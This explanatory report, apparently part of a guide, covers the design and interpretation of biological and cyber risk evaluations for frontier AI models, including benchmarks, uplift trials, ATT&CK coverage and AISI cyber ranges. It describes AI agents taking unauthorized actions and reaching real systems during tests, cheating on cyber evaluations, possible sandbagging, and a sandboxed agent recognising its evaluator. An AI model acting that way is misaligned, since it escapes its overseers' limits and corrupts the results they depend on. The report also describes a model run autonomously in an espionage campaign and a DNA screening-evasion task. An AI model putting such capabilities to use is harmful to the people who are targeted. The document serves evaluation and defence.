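Older tests measured textbook knowledge. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), published by Nathaniel Li and colleagues in 2024. Its biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions, and a main purpose was to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP correctly, but studies of a range of models found no significant uplift over the internet. The multiple-choice format is part of the problem, since a real attacker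 doesn't get a list of options that includes the right answer. WMDP was largely saturated by June 2025, when Ho and Berg compared the common biology tests for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity group SecureBio, comes closer to laboratory work. Its questions describe complex virology experiments, often with images, and the model has to troubleshoot them. The questions were meant to be useful in practice and to have no answers online. This is the troubleshooting test on which forecasters had underestimated AI. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

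Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench, a broad set of questions for biology research assistants. In one part of LAB-Bench, a model has to find errors added to published protocols, but an attacker could read the correct protocol instead.

But the virology test still makes the model's task easier, because each question includes a description of the experiment by somebody who knew which details mattered. A beginner may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may describe the wrong detail, and then the model has to work from a misleading account.

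### Testing several steps of one chain

SecureBio built ABC-Bench to test a chain of steps. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, argue that tasks are especially informative when they match individual steps of a pathway to harm, because the results can then help estimate whether a model could manage the whole pathway. Their three tasks concern the acquisition of a hazardous DNA sequence:

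- Fragment Design: design short pieces of DNA that a company could make and that would join into a longer sequence.
- Screening Evasion: disguise such pieces from the safety checks that DNA companies run on orders.
- Liquid Handling Robot: write the code for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA.

Eight models attempted each task ten times with tools such as a command line. For comparison, between 9 and 13 biologists with programming experience tried each task, with up to five hours and no AI assistance. Software graded the submissions and gave partial credit for each criterion they met. The best all-round results came from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview:

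| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Experts' mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Screening Evasion | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at Screening Evasion. The researchers excluded refusals from the scores. Counting them as failures would have made some of the most capable models look like the weakest. Excluding them, though, means the benchmark doesn't show whether those three models can do the most worrying step, so an evaluator who needs to know has to test versions that don't refuse.

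The comparison with experts also favors the models. The tasks required code, and some biologists lost points for programming errors in work they would normally do with a dedicated design tool. The researchers suspect that feedback between tasks would also have improved the human scores.

As a check on the robot task, OpenAI's o4-mini-high controlled a real robot. An assistant gave the model the manufacturer's instructions, the positions of the materials and photographs of the equipment, and passed back error messages until the code ran. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. The model had a higher success rate than in the simulated version, probably because it had not always checked its work there, whereas in the laboratory it kept correcting the code until it ran. A proxy can therefore be harder than the real step if it leaves out feedback that a real attacker would get.

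To estimate how often a model would complete the whole chain, an evaluator would have to run the steps in sequence and record complete successes. Multiplying Gemini's three scores (0.94 × 0.78 × 1.00 ≈ 0.73) does not give that estimate. The scores include partial credit, so 0.78 can mean that every attempt got most of the way and none finished. The researchers also tested each task separately, so no model had to continue with its own flawed output from an earlier step.

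According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, ABC-Bench covers only a narrow slice of the capabilities that an attacker would need. Liu and colleagues call the benchmark's reliance on code the most important limit on its coverage. RAND, an American research organisation, found that few benchmarks test AI agents on another computer-based step, choosing and using specialised biological design tools for sophisticated work.

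### The tests of GPT-6.2

In November 2026, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.2 that included several new biology tests. Turner (2026) quotes the test descriptions in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The tests extend to research and invention, which existing question sets barely cover.

For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model receives a hypothesis and some context, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Because the results were private, the model should not have been able to memorise them, but the sample is very small. A model that predicted 14 of the 21 correctly could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 83%.

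EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. OpenAI grades a method's accuracy separately from its novelty. The test is a proxy for scientific creativity, which could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate.

A third evaluation, from Sequitur Research, puts the model in charge of a simulated laboratory. Without human guidance after the start, the model has to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, design experiments to check the results, operate instruments and recover from mistakes. The project would take weeks in real life. But the simulation assumes an advanced, well-equipped facility, so a success would be weak evidence of what an attacker without one could do. OpenAI also has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result.

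OpenAI also gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version of the model without safeguards. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker with little specialist knowledge who was looking for ideas. They found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into novel threats. This is useful evidence about a step that the bacterial framework could easily miss, because its experts named only tasks that would stay stable for years. The prompts did not test how much the model would help an expert attacker, who could propose a combination and have the model work out the details.

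### Which tasks still tell models apart

As models improve, a long list can lose much of its value without getting any shorter. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied this problem at RAND with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

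P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones. A task reveals most about a model that has an even chance of solving it. In this version, the information from a task is a²P(1 − P), so a task that the model solves 98% of the time provides about a thirteenth as much information as one that it solves half the time.

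Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks are no longer informative, but a smaller group still separates the models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are linked in theory to real-world risk. An average score can hide such gains. Suppose a list has 900 easy tasks, which every leading model solves, and 100 hard ones. If a new model raises the success rate on the hard tasks from 10% to 50%, the overall score rises only from 91% to 95%.

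Builders should therefore count the informative tasks at each stage of the threat model. A list may have 200 production tasks but only five that a current model sometimes fails, and it may have no such tasks for another stage. The easy tasks are still useful, because if a strong model suddenly fails them, it may be refusing or sandbagging, or the test software may be broken. The link between the hard tasks and real danger remains a theory until somebody tests it in a study with people.

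### Trials with people

Chan and colleagues review most of the controlled trials. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *how to solve ai biosecurity* reports another, in which Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 helped people with tasks related to acquiring a weapon. The table also includes the AISI study of written protocols. Most of the studies compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet.

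| Trial | What people did | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 100 participants | Answered questions on creating a biological threat | At most a mild gain in accuracy, not statistically significant |
| RAND red-team exercise | Wrote attack plans | No statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Wrote plans for acquiring a weapon | 2.53 times the performance |
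| Randomised laboratory trial, mid-2025 models, 153 novices | Carried out steps of a virology workflow | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% without a model |
| Computer-based study, 2026 | Novices did eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks | 4.16 times the accuracy |
| AISI | Non-experts wrote a virus recovery protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |

The two earliest studies found little effect even on written work, but they used much weaker models. The large effects in the later studies all come from written or computer-based work. Only the randomised trial tested hands-on work, and it found modest gains in intermediate progress but no significant effect on finishing the work.

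That trial is weaker evidence of no effect than the two percentages may suggest, because they represent only four successes with AI and five without. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better, so the model might have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it.

The large effects are also hard to interpret. Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic compared scores with an internet baseline of 25% and set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that baseline. That is 125%, which nobody can reach if the scale stops at 100%. Anthropic had not published the scale or the grading rubric, so outsiders could not tell how close a factor of 2.53 came to a dangerous result.

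### Why test scores and trial results diverge

A model can beat virologists on a written test while people who use it do no better in the laboratory than people who use a search engine. One reason is that knowledge that is easy to find online counts towards the model's test score but gives its users no advantage over people who can look it up.

How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They recommend that trials report uplift separately for different groups, and that they measure physical work and recovery from failure separately from finding information, planning and troubleshooting.

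Modest help from a model is hard to detect in a long procedure. Suppose a workflow has five steps and an unaided novice completes each one 60% of the time. About 8% of novices finish (0.6^5). If a model raises the rate at each step to 70%, about 17% finish. In a trial with 77 people in each group, typically 13 people would finish with the model and 6 without it, and a standard test would miss the effect more than half the time. Intermediate progress is easier to detect, so a trial should measure it from the start.

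Ho and Berg warn that trials overestimate uplift if the proxy task is too simple or participants get a ready-made laboratory, and underestimate it if participants have much less time or motivation than a real attacker. Trials also take longer than written tests, so the models in a published trial are often out of date. The novices in the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those available in late 2026.

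For written tests, Ho and Berg consider a poor score a good sign and a high score ambiguous. This is compatible with the usual rule that a success is better evidence than a failure. A success proves that the model can do the proxy task, but if that task is easier than the real step, the model may still be unable to do the real step. If a model can't answer written questions about a technique even under strong elicitation, it probably can't coach somebody through it.

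### The dispute over hands-on skill

Much of the disagreement about biological risk concerns tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words. Some of it is physical and comes only from practice, like knowing how a healthy cell culture looks or how hard to press a pipette. Sceptics argue that a chatbot can't teach this. Ho and Berg add another sceptical argument, that laboratories for synthetic virology are expensive and an attacker would struggle to assemble one without attracting attention. They also quote a researcher who sees repeated real-world testing as the main obstacle. Ho and Berg examined the tests of eight AI companies and found that they barely covered these stages.

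Ho and Berg only partly agree with the sceptics. They write that virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above the other bottlenecks, and that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. They conclude that the companies' tests are not strong evidence that models enable amateurs to make weapons, but that nobody could rule it out. They therefore think Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautionary protections.

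Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down how to produce viruses. From these cases they identify elements of success in technical projects and argue that a model can explain these elements in words. They also questioned three models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

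Brent and McKelvey think the important untested ability is guiding a motivated person through all the key elements of a project. They want benchmarks based on the structure of the whole task. Sceptics would instead want to see someone who starts without a laboratory use such guidance to do the bench work.

Both sides have evidence that the other needs to explain. The laboratory trial supports the sceptics, because models did not significantly help novices to finish. Accurate instructions in a conversation do not prove that a reader could follow them, and we cannot tell from a single successful bomb-maker how many others tried and failed. But a trial measures ordinary participants over a limited period, and an attack needs only one unusually persistent person. If a model helps one novice in a thousand, a trial with 153 people will almost certainly miss the effect.

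Automation may also shift the dispute from manual skill to access to infrastructure. In the ABC-Bench experiment, a robot handled the liquids, so the person needed less manual skill, and access to the robot became the more important barrier. A list builder who treats hands-on skill as a permanent bottleneck could miss that change.

### From a trial result to a yearly risk

Even a clear trial result doesn't say how likely an attack is. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, converts one into the other for a single threat: an individual or very small group that engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. The model has six parameters:

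1. the number of people at each level of education
2. the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
3. the chance that the authorities or other defences would stop them
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it did

Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with a STEM bachelor's degree who can make a virus. It also helps people write attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory. Righetti counts about 20 million people with such degrees, so an increase from 1% to 11% would raise the number who can make a virus from 200,000 to 2.2 million.

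Across all groups and after allowing for defences, the number of people who could engineer a virus grows from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a similar median increase, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals run from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and from 0.15% to 13% with it, so the high end without AI is above the central estimate with it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tried a related method and concluded that the biological evidence was too thin to support any numerical threshold. It uses the calculation to identify what evidence is missing.

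A list builder can use Righetti's work in the same way, because it specifies a result that researchers could look for in a laboratory trial. The trial of 153 novices probably did not reach that result, since the top of the rough interval is 7 points. The comparison is loose because the participants differed from Righetti's graduates, the trial covered only parts of the work, and the models are now old. The calculation also assumes that AI doubles the share of science graduates who would try to make a virus in a given year, which no test of a model's abilities measures.

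## Building and checking a cyber task list

Cyberattacks have left decades of records, so anyone who builds a cyber task list can compare it with what attackers have actually done.

### The attack chain and the ATT&CK catalogue

The attack chain is a general description of how an intrusion unfolds. Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, divides it into seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker studies the target.
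2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares a malicious file or program.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets it to the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the attacker uses a weakness to run it.
5. Installation: the attacker makes the access last.
6. Command and control: the attacker sets up a channel for sending instructions to the compromised machine.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals data, encrypts files or does whatever else the attack was for.

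ATT&CK, the catalogue Murray and colleagues took their attack steps from, is more detailed. Its 14 tactics are an attacker's aims, such as getting into a network, avoiding detection or stealing passwords. Each tactic contains many techniques, or ways to achieve that aim.

The chain helps a builder notice when a list stops halfway through an attack, and the catalogue helps them notice when a list tests only one way of carrying out a stage. A builder who uses only the chain can miss lateral movement between machines. Attackers usually begin it after setting up command and control, but it isn't one of the seven stages, so a list can cover all seven and never test it.

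### Puzzles, single machines and networks

Capture-the-flag puzzles are the most common cyber tests. Software can mark the answers, so evaluators can run many puzzles. Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, object that the puzzles are deliberately vulnerable and contain hints that real targets seldom contain. People also publish solutions, which can end up in a model's training data. A failure is fairly easy to interpret, though, because the model was attempting one thing.

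A single-host test gives the model a whole machine or service to break into. The model has to find out what is running, choose a weakness and often gain higher privileges afterwards. The test has only one machine, so it can't include lateral movement.

On a multi-host range, the model has to explore a whole network, remember the passwords it finds, and work out which machine each one opens. MHBench, an academic test set, has ten such networks with 25 to 50 machines each. Ranges are slow to build. Britain's AISI needed five months to design, build and secure its hardest one, Zero Energy, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news report on the results.

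Failures on a range are also harder to interpret. If a model gets stuck at step 5 of a 32-step attack, the evaluator learns nothing about its ability at the 27 steps after it. Evaluators can test later steps by starting some runs further along. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to start some runs outside the network and others with a foothold inside it.

### Google DeepMind's framework

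In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a task list from records of real attacks. They argue that the main danger of AI in this area is a collapse in the cost of attacks. Finding a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, can take experts months, which deters many attackers. If a model does most of the work, more people can afford the attack. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods.

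To fill the basket, they used a record of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google's threat analysts. The record includes the use of Google's Gemini models by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. They combined it with databases of past incidents, then selected attacks that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to become easier with AI. This gave seven archetypes:

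- phishing, which uses deceptive messages
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overloads a system
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page
- zero-day attacks

These archetypes overlap. Phishing is a way of getting in, SQL injection exploits one type of flaw, and ransomware does its damage near the end of an attack. A ransomware attack can begin with phishing, as one of the paper's phishing examples does. The archetypes help find attacks that a list has missed, but a builder who counts tests per archetype may count the same attack twice.

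Rodriguez and colleagues next analyzed which phases of an attack are bottlenecks. They studied detailed timelines of real intrusions from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each phase in historical attacks. To test the bottleneck phases, they chose 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs. Some required finding and exploiting a flaw on one machine, some required avoiding detection, and others simulated an attack on a network. Because the challenges were private, a model was unlikely to have seen the solutions in training.

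The team ran the 50 challenges on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11:

| Difficulty | Solved |
|---|---|
| Strawman (a check that the model can follow instructions) | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 |

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That result is out of date, but the test design is still worth studying. The model succeeded most often at avoiding detection (40%) and least often at exploiting vulnerabilities (6.25%). Most evaluators had concentrated on exploitation and paid least attention to some of the model's strongest skills. The samples were small, however; one success in 16 attempts gives exactly 6.25%.

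The failures are also weaker evidence than they look. The model could enter only 30 commands per challenge, a tight limit for tasks the paper describes as challenging even for experienced practitioners. Many times, the model failed because it made simple syntax errors or kept trying small variations of an approach that wasn't working. AISI has since found that raising the limits on computing changes both AI agents' measured ability and how fast it seems to grow.

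The challenges measured whether a model succeeded, although the framework is about cost. A model that solves no challenges alone might still halve the time an expert needs. To detect this, a builder has to time people working with and without the model.

### How six benchmarks divide their tasks

Missotten and colleagues at KU Leuven and Belgium's Royal Military Academy checked the content of six public benchmarks against ATT&CK. For five, they used labels or related concepts that the benchmarks' creators had supplied. They classified the sixth, MHBench, themselves from its published description. The table gives the percentage of each benchmark's tasks under each ATT&CK tactic.

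| Tactic | MHBench | AutoAttacker | GoAD | 3CB | NYU CTF | AI-Pentest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 11 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 47 |
| Resource development | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Initial access | 6 | 17 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Execution | 3 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| Persistence | 0 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Privilege escalation | 21 | 11 | 0 | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| Defence evasion | 0 | 11 | 0 | 13 | 23 | 0 |
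| Credential access | 7 | 11 | 40 | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| Discovery | 21 | 6 | 40 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Lateral movement | 11 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Collection | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Command and control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Exfiltration | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Impact | 1 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly half of AI-Pentest is reconnaissance, and failing all of that half would give no evidence about whether a model can carry out lateral movement. In GoAD, a practice network built on Microsoft's software for managing users, 80% of the tasks involve stealing credentials and exploring the network. These choices may suit each benchmark's purpose, but results on either one would not support a claim about a whole attack.

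Missotten and colleagues consider MHBench the strongest of the six in concept because its attacks run across a network from start to finish, though it covers only ten of the 14 tactics and has no Windows machines. A builder who only counted tactics would rank 3CB higher, since it has the widest coverage, with tasks in 13. But 3CB's scenarios have only about one target machine each, so a model never has to use what it learned on one computer to get into the next.

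Missotten and colleagues argue that the benchmarks neglect what attackers do after getting in. Persistence, privilege escalation, lateral movement and collection require a foothold, and together they make up 10% to 42% of the tasks. They write that attackers spend about 80% of their time on lateral movement. That figure comes from a security company's 2016 white paper, which is no longer online, so it shouldn't serve as a weight in a task list. Time is also a poor guide to difficulty, because an attacker may spend days waiting for an administrator to log in.

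### What attackers have used AI for

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity using its Claude models. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observed actions, covering 482 techniques across all 14 tactics.

Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. The largest category was defence evasion, such as disguising malicious code so that security software would not recognise it, which appeared in 84.4% of accounts. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude for lateral movement.

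The benchmarks have a different emphasis. The middle column below averages the six benchmarks, giving each the same weight:

| Tactic | Average share of benchmark tasks | Observed use of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Resource development | 1% | Tool development in 69% of accounts |
| Defence evasion | 8%, with none in three of the six | 84.4% of accounts; more than 8.7% of actions |
| Privilege escalation | 12% | 2.4% of actions |
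| Lateral movement | 6% | 6.5% of accounts; 0.7% of actions |

A tactic's share of benchmark tasks can be compared with its share of observed actions, but not with its share of accounts, because one account can appear under many tactics. By that comparison, the benchmarks give lateral movement about eight times its weight in observed use, and privilege escalation five times. They give very little weight to developing tools. Attackers do that work on their own computers before they touch the target, so a test that begins with a vulnerable machine doesn't naturally include it.

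Missotten and colleagues think lateral movement gets too little attention. The counts from banned accounts seem to suggest it gets too much, but they measure how often people sought help with a step. An attacker may have done the step without help or never reached it.

Lateral movement also matters more than its frequency suggests. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat posed by the user, how much the model could contribute and the likely damage. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall, and lateral movement was the strongest sign of a dangerous user among the techniques. This link may be partly built into the score, since they describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight. The link is still plausible, because a person who needs help moving through a network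 has probably already broken into it.

### Why banned accounts are a biased yardstick

The 832 accounts are not a random sample of attackers, or even of attackers who use AI. They include only accounts that Anthropic detected, and a careful user who splits a project across several accounts is harder to detect. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours long and open conversations. An attacker who runs an open-weight model, which anybody can download, leaves no record at Anthropic.

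This gap may be growing. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because they could combine hacking software designed for security testing with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

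The records also reflect what earlier models could do. People stop asking for help that doesn't work, and Claude refuses some requests. If a model from 2025 was poor at lateral movement, few accounts would show lateral movement. A builder who therefore removed it from the task list would not notice when a new model became good at it. The record of 12,000 attempts that Google DeepMind used has the same problem.

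Observed use is therefore more helpful for deciding which tests to add than which to remove. If attackers often use AI for a step that the list doesn't test, the list has a gap. But if nobody has yet used AI for a step, the builder still has to consider whether attackers would use a more capable model for it. Recorded use already changed between the first and second halves of Anthropic's study, with the share of accounts that had at least a medium risk score rising from 33% to 56%. Use of AI to discover accounts on a compromised network grew, while its use to develop tools declined. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

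### The most dangerous attacker looked ordinary

The actor with the highest risk score in Anthropic's study, the maximum of 100, ran an espionage campaign that broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic disrupted the campaign in 2025. The actor used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, which was more than the median account's 16 techniques but fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so technique counts explained only about 7% of the variation in risk scores.

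The campaign stood out for how it combined techniques. Its operators built software around Claude that let the model carry out long parts of the attack. The model explored networks, chose what to try next and adjusted when it met unexpected systems, while people set the strategy and kept control of the final data theft. All 13,873 actions fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, but it has no entries for the behaviour that made this campaign so dangerous, which was chaining steps without a human and selecting targets autonomously. Guru and colleagues want new categories for this behaviour and have begun discussing them with MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK.

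A task list could therefore include a test for each of the 482 techniques and still miss the ability that mattered most, so the builder has to add tests for it separately. Useful tests would check whether a model can build on its own earlier results, change plans after a failure, decide which machine to attack next, and keep going for hours without help.

*CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), is meant to test these abilities. Irregular's staff study real incidents, extract the decisions the attackers faced, and arrange them as attack trees, which are diagrams of what each step requires and where it can lead. They then build new networks around the trees so that a model can't rely on remembered solutions. The tests have three levels: a single task, a path along one branch of the tree, and a whole campaign with several possible routes. Some environments contain monitoring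 tools that react to the attack and simulated employees who vary in how easily they are deceived.

According to Irregular, models often do well at separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own errors. This suggests that single-task tests overestimate risk, because a model that can't combine its skills is less dangerous than its task scores suggest, though Irregular draws the opposite conclusion. Single-task tests can underestimate a model for a different reason, which is that a puzzle usually has one intended solution, and a model that misses it might have found another way through a real network.

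Irregular acknowledges that its environments are still artificial, that it only coarsely measures how errors build up, and that it doesn't fully cover teams of models. Its tests are private, which protects them from contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking how closely they resemble the incidents they are based on.

### Ranges in 2026

Models have quickly learned to carry out whole attacks on AISI's ranges. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It typically takes human professionals about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the later results for Mythos and GPT-5.5.

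| Range | Model | Runs that finished the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
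| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

On a cyber range with many steps, a small improvement in skill can have a large effect. If a model had the same chance of completing each of 32 steps and could not retry, a 96.3% success rate per step would let it finish the attack about 30% of the time, and a 99% rate about 72% of the time. Real runs allow retries, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why evaluators should record how far each run gets. AISI reported that in April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Opus 4.6 never completed the full attack, so a score that counted only complete attacks would have missed its partial progress.

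Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026, is more demanding. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the network follows many standard defensive practices. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers did not deliberately plant any route to compromise, so the models had to find unintended ones. This reduces a general weakness of task lists, which is that a test with planted routes covers only the attacks its designer thought of.

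Thesis9 describes several limits of the result. The network had automated defences but no security team to notice and respond to the attack. It was smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud systems and no real users. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. The test is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking in from outside. Twelve successes in 12 runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably defeat this network, but because every run repeated the same task, they are weak evidence of how many other networks it could defeat.

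Google DeepMind's argument about falling costs makes the cost of a run relevant too. The median successful run cost about $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Computing costs that low would stop very few attackers.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different prompts. An evaluator with only these results could have concluded that hardened networks were still out of reach, but that conclusion would have held for a few months at most.

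### When models outgrow the tests

Cyber tests saturate quickly. *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy noze, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. The model scored 39.0% on a version that OpenAI had rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym.

The drop from 100% to 39.0% could mean that the model had learned about the older flaws in training, or that the recent flaws are harder. To tell which, an evaluator could have human experts attempt both sets. If the experts found the sets equally difficult, memorisation would be the more likely explanation. Either way, a builder who uses known flaws should expect to replace them every few months.

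Another approach is to use real products. FrontierCyber, also from Irregular, gives models software and hardware with no planted flaws and no predefined route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model left most of the Medium and Hard challenges unsolved and solved none at the Elite level. The model still found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, including some in widely used software.

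These unsolved challenges only weakly support an inability claim, because many attackers never need to do anything so difficult. The NCSC said that none of the AI-assisted attacks it had seen exploited new weaknesses. An attacker can get in through an old flaw that a company hasn't fixed, without finding a new one. The hardest challenges are useful for comparing the best models, but a list also needs ordinary attacks on ordinary targets, carried out quickly and many times.

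Evaluators also have to check that a success is genuine. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating is harder to define on a range without a planted route, because any unexpected way into the target network is a legitimate success, while an attack on the testing infrastructure is not. Evaluators have to define cheating in advance and then read the records of the runs.

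It is largely settled that the strongest models have dangerous cyber abilities. Thesis9 reports that, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, both models in the release meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. AISI says that its own results, obtained with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, support the rating. OpenAI now relies on such safeguards to limit misuse. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Like refusals in biology, these refusals are evidence about safeguards, not ability.

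Cyber task lists are still needed for weaker models and for open-weight models, whose users can remove safeguards. Developers may want to make inability claims about these models. AISI wrote its 2024 template for inability arguments with cyber claims in mind. But these claims can become outdated quickly. In 2026, AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

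### Realism and containment

A more realistic cyber test gives the model more of what an attacker would have, including internet access. In the summer of 2026, this caused real harm or came close to it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unauthorized actions in AISI's tests.

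AISI restricted internet access, monitored runs live, and reconsidered the design of its cyber tests and test environments. It disabled internet access throughout the Zero Energy runs.

Isolating the test network makes a model's failures weaker evidence than its successes. Without the internet, a model can't look up documentation, download a tool, read about a flaw published last week or study the target's staff. Success is strong evidence because a real attacker would have had more help, but a model that fails may have lacked something any attacker could get in a minute. Evaluators can compensate by copying common tools and reference material into the sealed network and building imitation websites and employees for the model to investigate. They should also record what they left out, so that nobody later assumes the model would have failed with internet access too.

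An agent can still work out that it is being tested in an isolated environment. When AISI ran an agent in a sandbox on its research platform, the agent identified the institute by name and reconstructed some of its research activities, despite countermeasures. A model that recognises a test may hold back or take more risks than it otherwise would, and either would distort the result.

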